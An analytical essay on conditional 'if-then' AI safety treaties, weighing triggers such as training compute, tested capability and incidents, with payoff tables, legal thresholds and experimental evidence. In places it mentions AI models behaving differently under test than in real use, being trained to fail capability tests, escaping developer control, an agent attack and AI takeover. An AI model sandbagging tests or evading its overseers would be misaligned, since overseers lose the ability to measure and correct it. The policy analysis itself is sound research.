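It would therefore matter a great deal whose institute decides. For security reasons, institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on their own country's models, and would have to accept each other's results for the rest. An optimistic government could then sign without much fear of a pause, because its own institute would judge its companies. But its pessimistic partner would get less protection than the treaty seems to offer.

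### The argument that optimists would accept

In 2023, METR argued that policies of this kind are desirable under both high and low estimates of risk. If the tests are accurate enough, development stops where dangerous capabilities appear and continues where the worries were overblown. Karnofsky's primer describes his example as a possible compromise between people who expect the capability very soon and people who expect it much later or never, who might expect to do little more than run tests. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" for much the same reason.

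This argument has four premises:

1. The obligation costs very little until the trigger fires.
2. The optimist thinks the trigger is unlikely to fire.
3. If it does fire, the optimist will agree that the safeguards are worth having.
4. The test detects real danger and rarely gives a false alarm.

The only costs Transformer counts before the trigger fires are making a plan and testing models regularly. But by Karnofsky's criteria, good triggers require safeguards that are hard to put in place, so a developer that wants them ready must start early. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own deadline. An optimistic developer could save this money by not preparing and accepting a pause if it turned out to be wrong, but the pause would then last longer.

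An optimist who expects AI progress to stall can sign an if-then obligation without expecting its trigger to fire, but one who expects very capable AI soon and thinks it will be safe should expect a capability trigger to fire.

There is some evidence that optimists would change their minds if certain conditions were met. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three forecasters who expect a much faster transformation set out what they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world would not be normal at all if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

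However, a badly chosen treaty trigger, such as benchmark scores, could fire without convincing Narayanan and Kapoor that the safeguards were needed. Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark that the leading developers had cited in several recent technical reports. But Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do real jobs.

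The premise about accurate tests is the weakest. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Karnofsky calls this situation, in which developers can't show that the risk is either low or high, a "grey zone". A trigger that fires when developers can't show that a model is safe may fire years before one that requires proof of danger, and an optimist will tend to see the earlier one as a false alarm.

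Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposing proposals for if-then obligations. Luca Righetti proposes tests so demanding that a positive result would clearly persuade policymakers, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose requiring developers to provide evidence of safety. An optimist would find Righetti's version much easier to sign.

### What an optimist expects to gain

We now replace the previous section's perfect warning with a more realistic one. The *warning probability* is the chance that the trigger fires before the harm, in a world where the harm would otherwise occur. Suppose this probability is 80%, and a party must adopt the constraint, at a cost of 100 units, only if the trigger fires.

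One optimist from the first section doubts that powerful AI is coming. Its 0.1% risk estimate combines a 1% chance that such AI arrives with a 10% danger if it does. Allowing for false alarms, this optimist might give the trigger a 2% chance of firing, so its expected loss from signing is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. The constraint would be worth 5 units to it if a warning were certain to come in time. With an 80% chance of a timely warning, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, which exceeds the expected loss, so the optimist signs.

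Another optimist expects powerful AI but thinks it will be safe. Its overall risk estimate is also 0.1%, so its expected benefit is still 4 units. But if it thinks the trigger has a 90% chance of firing, it expects to give up 90 units by complying, so it refuses to sign. The conditional treaty would leave it 86 units worse off, which is hardly better than the 95 units it would lose under the unconditional one.

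A party could also be optimistic about both. If it puts the chance of arrival at 1% and the danger at 0.2%, its overall estimate of the risk is 0.002%.

| What the optimist believes | Chance the trigger fires | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Net result of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is unlikely but would be dangerous | 2% | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Powerful AI is likely but would be safe | 90% | 90 | 4 | −86 |
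| Powerful AI is unlikely and would be safe | 2% | 2 | 0.08 | −1.92 |

The party in the last row thinks the trigger will almost certainly never fire, so it expects to give up little, but that gives it no reason of its own to sign. An optimist has such a reason only if it believes the trigger would be a sign of real danger if it fired.

An optimist gains from signing only if it would want the constraint anyway once the trigger had fired. The first optimist sees a 0.08% chance that a catastrophe is coming and the trigger gives warning of it (0.001 × 0.8), and a 2% chance that the trigger fires for any reason. Once the trigger had fired, it would therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08 / 2 = 4%, which is above the 2% break-even point for the constraint in the first section. The same calculation gives about 0.09% for the second optimist and 0.08% for the third.

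The first optimist's decision therefore doesn't depend on how soon it expects powerful AI. Suppose recent progress persuades it that powerful AI is ten times as likely to arrive and the trigger ten times as likely to fire. Its expected cost rises to 20 units and its expected benefit to 40, so it has more reason than before to sign the conditional treaty. Its estimate of the overall risk is now 1%, which is still too low for it to sign an unconditional one.

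Its original gain of 2 units is fragile, though. It disappears if planning and testing cost 2 units, if false alarms raise the chance of firing to 4%, or if a pause costs 200 units by the time it is due. Better tests reduce false alarms but usually cost more, so it may be hard to lower either the false-alarm rate or the cost without raising the other.

The third optimist also refuses. It would lose almost 100 units by signing an unconditional treaty but less than 2 by signing the if-then treaty, so a pessimist could cover the smaller loss with a very small payment.

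### Which triggers suit which optimists

A capability trigger can persuade optimists who doubt that powerful AI is coming but would take it seriously if it came. All six of Karnofsky's suggestions are capability triggers. In 2023 he hoped for wider support, including from people who thought the risks were real and close but expected safety research to keep up with them. Based on the calculation, many of these people would probably refuse to sign, because they expect both the capability and the safeguards to arrive without a treaty.

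Optimists who trust AI will sign only if the trigger is evidence that the systems themselves are dangerous, such as a model that escapes its developer's control in real use. Such an optimist might give this a 1% chance. Such evidence tends to come late, so suppose the warning probability is only 40%. The expected cost is then 1 unit and the expected benefit is 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, so the optimist signs. An optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming could sign on similar terms. But a later warning is worth less to the pessimist, who may not find the bargain worthwhile.

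A computation threshold that triggers the full constraint suits neither optimist, since developers will probably cross it through ordinary commercial progress. It can work if crossing it triggers only audits, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. If the audits were certain to happen and reduced each party's payoff by 1 unit, the first optimist in the table would still have a net gain of 1 unit.

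For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would bring a strong response if a developer crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

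This fits the calculation, because transparency places little burden on developers whether or not anything dangerous happens, while people who expect AI to automate research soon would expect a red line on such automation to restrict developers soon. But some interviewees had a separate worry, that certain remedies might be worse than the problem. The sample was also small, with only 25 of the 182 invited researchers taking part.

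Transformer challenges sceptics who call for "evidence-based" AI policy to say what evidence would persuade them to act, and suggests that those who refuse may want no regulation. This test is useful if pessimists apply it carefully. A sincerely optimistic party can reject every capability trigger because it expects capable AI to be safe, but it should still be able to describe something an AI system might do that would change its mind. A party that can't is unlikely to sign any conditional treaty.

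### The dispute over whether the idea has failed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, led the change and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the discussion that followed, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, declared if-then commitments dead.

Around 2023, some people who feared AI wanted to persuade governments to start slowing it down. Others thought policymakers weren't ready for that, and asked them only to agree to slow down later if AI crossed certain thresholds. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had moved to these conditional plans. He thought the plans had achieved little. He said that no company or country had really signed up, that the few that tried something similar regretted it, and that nobody had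 found a way to build capability tests into law.

He argued that direct measures had attracted more interest. He pointed to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, to members of Congress who wanted a moratorium on new data centres, and to the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on developers even if no dangerous capability has appeared.

Karnofsky agreed that some of the original hopes for if-then commitments now looked untenable. But he blamed a lack of political will to slow AI down in any way, and thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no willingness to limit the size of training runs, whereas companies had changed their behaviour by testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match. He also saw significant elements of the if-then approach in SB 53, a later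 California law, and in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

Habryka's claim that no company signed up is too strong. By September 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. His claim is closer to the truth for promises that would make a company pause. Karnofsky himself writes that regulation had not come close to requiring pauses, and that he doesn't expect any leading company to pause for long because of a voluntary policy.

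The evidence for direct measures is no stronger. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill is also an awkward example for Habryka because Karnofsky could cite it too. According to Transformer, it would have required companies to write and follow their own if-then commitments.

The two men were also comparing measures of very different severity. A moratorium on data centres is harsh and starts at once, while a duty to publish a safety plan is mild. Legislators who prefer the plan may do so because it is milder, not because it is conditional. A fairer test would be to offer the same legislators the same restriction in two forms, one that starts immediately and one that starts only after a trigger. If the sceptical legislators were no more willing to vote for the second, that would seriously weaken the argument that optimists would accept if-then obligations.

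It would also help to know why governments have refused. If they mostly expect powerful AI and think it will be safe, the calculation predicts their lack of interest in capability triggers, and a trigger based on evidence of danger might interest them more. We can learn less about this from Anthropic's retreat, because Karnofsky's main objection was to a company slowing down alone while its rivals carried on, and a treaty would bind the rivals too.

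## What a pessimist gains if the trigger comes late

An if-then obligation protects nobody if the harm comes before the trigger fires. An optimistic party can accept that weakness because it expects little harm anyway. A pessimistic party signs to get protection, so its gain depends mainly on the warning probability, which is the chance that the trigger fires before the harm occurs.

Suppose the pessimist thinks the trigger has a 50% chance of firing. The pessimist then expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50 units by complying. A constraint that was certain to start in time would be worth 500 units to the pessimist, so with an 80% warning probability the treaty's expected benefit is 0.8 × 500 = 400 units. With a 10% warning probability the expected benefit is only 50 units, which equals the expected loss, so the pessimist is indifferent to whether the treaty is signed.

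| Warning probability | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net result for the pessimist | Chance of catastrophe that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | +400 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 400 | 50 | +350 | 6% |
| 40% | 200 | 50 | +150 | 8% |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 9.5% |

An unconditional treaty would also leave the pessimist 400 units better off. If the warning probability is above 90%, the pessimist should prefer the conditional treaty, because the parties avoid the constraint whenever the trigger doesn't fire. Between 10% and 90%, the pessimist would rather have the constraint at once, but should still sign the conditional treaty if the optimist will accept nothing else.

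In these figures, a trigger that fires the day before a disaster counts as a success. If the safeguards are only partly ready when the disaster happens, and remove a quarter of the risk instead of half, an 80% chance of a warning is worth 200 units to the pessimist, not 400.

### Why a warning may come too late

Developers test their models at intervals, so a model may pass the trigger between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for planning to test again when it notices a meaningful gain in a model's abilities. By then the gain may be too large for the safeguards. Faster progress makes this more likely, and Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. As an illustration, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project,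 says that at full speed it might take a year and a half to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task.

Tests can also miss abilities a model already has. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), models can behave differently in tests than in real use. A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by checking the company's research for signs of it.

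A trigger tied to public release can't fire for a model that a company uses only internally, for example to speed up its own research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that such rules give companies a reason to release less, which leaves outsiders knowing less about what the best models can do. Spies might also steal a model, or the methods for building it, before its developer tries to release it.

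Even after a prompt warning, governments need time to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sets out a way for them to decide what they must have ready before a crisis. They divide a scenario into points in time, then work out when a well-meaning government would both know and agree that it should use a particular response, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. Suppose a dangerous ability appears six months before it would cause a disaster. If testing takes one month, arguing over the results takes two and building the safeguards takes four, the safeguards arrive a month late.

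### The case for restraint before any trigger

Some pessimists would therefore rather not wait for a trigger. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, argued on 1 December 2026 that an early pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, after which the two countries could negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, Lifland argued, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown would probably not be enough.

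The group's forecasts suggest that mild measures gain little time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this policy, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Holding back one large training run for six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a much stronger measure, which would let companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that it would cause a delay of about a year, which they think is probably still too little to prevent an AI takeover.

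These estimates are rough and come from one group's modelling. But if they are even roughly right, a party that thinks safety needs years can't gain that much time by braking only in the last few months.

Westover compares waiting for danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. The plan is bad even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. A late pause might also surprise other countries and leave them too little time to negotiate. Westover thinks there is already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe, including the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. In effect, he thinks a reasonable trigger has already fired. A treaty that had named such an attack in advance might have settled whether it had, but without one each side can interpret the attack as it likes.

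Pessimists disagree about when strong restrictions should begin. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was confident that they should begin by roughly the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for reaching that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting strong restrictions immediately would be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good.

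The case for acting early is strong if the pessimist is right about the risk. But it gives the optimist no new reason to sign, because an optimist can accept everything Westover writes about brakes and still doubt that the danger exists.

### The case for waiting

If AI turns out to be safe, waiting may lead to deaths it could have prevented. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He also expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly instead of guessing from weaker ones. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely. The length of the pause should depend on safety tests, much as in an if-then obligation.

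This plan needs a high probability of warning. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe happens when people launch the system, so they can stop just before launch and study it safely. The plan would fail if the system escaped or the wrong people got hold of it during the study. The tests he imagines are also weak. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails any one test only 10% of the time, although repeated tests would catch more such systems.

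Safety researchers also have less reason to wait for better models now that models have improved. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

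A pause might also be hard to end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that a pause would probably end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, and that stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping too much. Investors would probably return if AI still promised large profits, but a long delay would matter a lot to someone who expects to die during it.

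Some early safety work wouldn't delay AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers. Safety knowledge is worth more if gained early because it reduces the danger at every later stage. If the company moves computing power from serving customers to early safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. More capable AI still arrives on schedule, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The starting risks are assumptions, and an optimist would assume much smaller ones.

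### Experiments with a hidden threshold

The parties disagree partly about where the danger begins. Climate negotiators have a similar problem, because nobody knows exactly how much warming would cause a sudden disaster. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if the threshold is known and avoiding the disaster is worth enough, a treaty can work without outside enforcement, because the threat of disaster deters countries from breaking it.

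*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea on 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. The students first announced non-binding targets and pledges, then all bought their chips at the same time.

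Half the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and that a computerised wheel would choose the threshold after they had bought their chips. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the disaster. Of the 20 that didn't, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and it struck all of them. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80. In another part of the design, uncertainty about how much money a disaster would cost had no significant effect.

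The students' incentives explain the difference. With the threshold spread over a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The chip also pays its buyer €0.05, but it costs €1. Buying it makes sense only if the range is narrower than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four out of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. A modest improvement in the science may therefore change nothing unless it brings the uncertainty below a certain level.

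In AI, better evidence would probably arrive partway through. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a similar ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then unexpectedly received a warning before the sixth round that narrowed the range. Groups that got no warning had an average 42% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance was 38% with a vague warning ($84–156) and 61% with a precise one ($108–132), although with ten groups per version the rise to 61% could be due to chance. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90% chance.

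None of these experiments tested disagreement, because everyone in a group knew the same range and the same odds. An optimist about AI may think the threshold is far beyond anything developers will soon build, or that there isn't one. More restraint is then worth almost nothing to the optimist, just as one more chip was worth little to the students. Disagreement could well be as damaging as shared uncertainty. An if-then obligation avoids part of the problem, since the parties only have to agree on where the obligation starts. But passing an agreed trigger does no damage in itself, so fear of disaster won't be a reason to comply, as it was for students who knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest penalties instead, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

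The laboratory results may understate the chance of cooperation on AI, because the students had relatively little to lose. A fair share of 150 chips cost a student €6 and a disaster cost €15, whereas in the worked example the loss from a catastrophe is a hundred times the loss from the constraint. If the students had stood to lose €150, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and cooperation could have survived even the range from 100 to 200. A larger potential loss helps only if the parties agree that the catastrophe is a real possibility.

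AI is harder in other ways. The students were equals and added their efforts together, but one reckless developer could cause a disaster despite everyone else's restraint. The students also knew the odds of each threshold, which nobody knows for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether this matters. In some studies groups did worse when they didn't know the odds, and in others there was no significant difference.

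### Earlier triggers and safety margins

The best trigger for the pessimist is the earliest one that the optimist will still accept. Suppose a more sensitive trigger raises the warning probability from 80% to 90% and, in the pessimist's view, the chance of firing from 50% to 60%. The pessimist's net gain rises from 350 to 450 − 60 = 390 units. But if the change also raises the chance of firing from 2% to 5% in the view of the optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming, that optimist would expect to lose 5 units and gain 4.5, so it would no longer sign.

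A pessimist can also gain by accepting a fairly late trigger. The previous section described one based on evidence of danger, with a warning probability of 40%, which might suit optimists who trust AI. If the pessimist gives it a 20% chance of firing, signing is worth 0.4 × 500 − 20 = 180 units. This is about half the value of signing with a trigger that has an 80% warning probability, but much better than no treaty.

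The parties could also add a safety margin, like the buffer in Karnofsky's example, but people seem reluctant to do so. In the Australian experiment, a group that received the precise warning could have made itself completely safe by contributing $132, only $2 more per person than an equal share of the expected threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues found that only two in ten did.

The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This safety margin wouldn't depend on anyone noticing danger. The rule would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might therefore accept it, because they would expect it to change little. An optimist who expected rapid and safe progress would have much more to lose.

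### Monitoring and preparation before a trigger

Other duties can apply from the first day without restricting development much. Larsen and Dean propose that companies report how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. A sudden shift towards research could be a signal for other parties to test more often. Auditors would also need access to internal models, because otherwise a company could reach the trigger without anyone outside knowing.

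Preparation shortens the time between the trigger and working safeguards. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing auditors and agreeing on their access in advance, developing ways to verify a pause, and trying out restrictions on a small scale. One trial would require companies to spend 5–20% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. Preparation could also make the eventual constraint less disruptive. Without it, an international pause might require countries to shut down most of their AI chips, because they would have no other reliable way to check on each other.

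Preparing before knowing which safety methods will work may carry only a small risk. Gan finds that committing a constant share of computing power to safety in advance is only slightly worse than choosing the share once the facts are known. The exception is safety research that also makes AI more capable, which can be hard to avoid.

Suppose monitoring and preparation raise the probability of a warning from 40% to 60%. The improvement is worth 0.2 × 500 = 100 units to the pessimist and 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit to the optimist. The optimist would pay no more than 1 unit for these measures, while the pessimist would still gain after paying 50. A treaty could therefore have the pessimist fund the auditors and the testing, and mainly ask the optimist to provide access.

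## Whether triggers should measure compute, capability or harm

Parties who can't agree on the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on how many chips a data centre holds, or on how many people in a laboratory finished a task. Painter (2025) argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that much of the disagreement about AI policy comes from differing intuitions about how fast AI will progress. Parties can leave that disagreement unsettled if they name a specific danger, a test for it and the safeguards it would require.

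Choosing what to measure can restart the argument, though, because the parties have to agree on what counts as evidence of danger, which is close to what divided them in the first place. In the worked example, the optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and wants the constraint only if that chance exceeds 2%, so a trigger has to be strong enough evidence to raise that estimate twentyfold. Both sides may accept a measurement as accurate while the optimist considers it weak evidence of danger.

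Negotiators have four main options for what a trigger should measure: the computation used to train a model (*training compute*), what the model can do in a test or experiment (*tested capability*), how much AI research AI itself carries out, and the number of incidents in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so.

| Trigger | How well it tracks danger | How outsiders can check it | How a developer could get round it | Warning time |
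|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well each year | Number of chips and how long they ran | Copy a larger model, or spend more computation after training | Long, because the developer knows the figure before training starts |
| Tested capability | Fairly well, but results are often ambiguous | Access to the model and skilled testers | Choose easy tests, or train the model to fail them | Moderate, but slow tests can use it up |
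| AI's share of AI research | Well for runaway progress, poorly for other dangers | The company's internal records | Record AI's work as human work | Short if progress speeds up |
| Recorded incidents | Best | Public harm is visible, but near misses are not | Look for fewer incidents, or report fewer | Shortest |

### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text in small pieces, called tokens, and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform.

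The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an approximation that works for many large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training compute is about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

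The annex also gives a method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at half speed would reach the same total in about six weeks. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the running time can therefore check a developer's figure without seeing the model, which is the main attraction of compute as a trigger.

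Deciding which computation to count takes judgement. The European Commission (2025) includes the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even if it later discards the data, but leaves out failed experiments and safety tests. In *distillation*, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, it also leaves out the larger model's training. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁵.

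### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

That difference could matter because the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text of the law, regulators presume that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and treat it as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set theirs at 10²⁶. The model with 400 billion parameters would fall under the European rule but not the American ones.

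A developer that crosses one of these lines must do things such as publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks or report serious incidents, but it can continue its work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that uses compute for a much harsher purpose. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence until it is safe.

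| Rule | Operations | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume a systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Ban |
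| Draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban |

The ban would have covered some models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. To stop developers from training in secret, the treaty would also require anyone whose chips have more total computing power than 16 H100s to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

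Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also favor a numerical limit because it prevents disputes over wording, and they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

When the two leading states disagree, which one prevails under the draft depends on the decision. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so the more worried state can block it. But a lasting change to the thresholds also needs both states' consent. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower a threshold immediately, but after thirty days the less worried state can reverse the change by withholding its approval.

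The optimist in the worked example would refuse this treaty anyway, because its main restrictions apply from the start. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

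| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Operations needed if it improves 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

At the slower rate, a developer could almost reach this ability after two years without breaking the draft treaty's ban. At the faster rate, it wouldn't even have to report the training run. The treaty has little room for error even at the slower rate, since after one year a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²⁴ operations. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

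These averages may overstate how much small developers gain from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. Developers who kept building the largest models gained by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who stayed small gained far less. If so, a cap on compute would also slow the improvements that undermine it, and a secret project with a few chips would benefit less than the table suggests. The threshold would still go out of date, but perhaps slowly enough for regular revisions to keep up.

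A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computation on each task (*inference compute*). For example, the developer might ask the model for a hundred answers and keep the best one. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The model's training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference compute.

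Other methods exploit the definition of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how distillation can give a model similar abilities with much less computation. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A company could stay under a threshold by starting from someone else's powerful model and adding very little computation of its own.

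Almost everyone who follows the EU's threshold seems to think it is out of date, but they disagree on whether to raise or lower it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

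If the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it should rise as developers spend more on training, but if it is meant to pick out models above a fixed level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", which is compatible with either purpose. Optimists about AI risk will tend to favour the first and pessimists the second.

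The treaty could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year without a new negotiation, but the parties would have to agree on the rate. Over three years, the lowest estimate implies dividing the threshold by 27, and the highest implies dividing it by 216,000.

### What a laboratory trial could settle

Tests of what a model can do avoid most of this drift, because they measure the ability directly. But their results can fall in the grey zone Karnofsky described. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, and that the long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results.

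Anthropic doesn't name the trial, but it was probably the one run by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on biology, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, was one of the funders. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

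The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Nobody taught them how to do the three core tasks, which were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

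This result gives optimists only weak support, because so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

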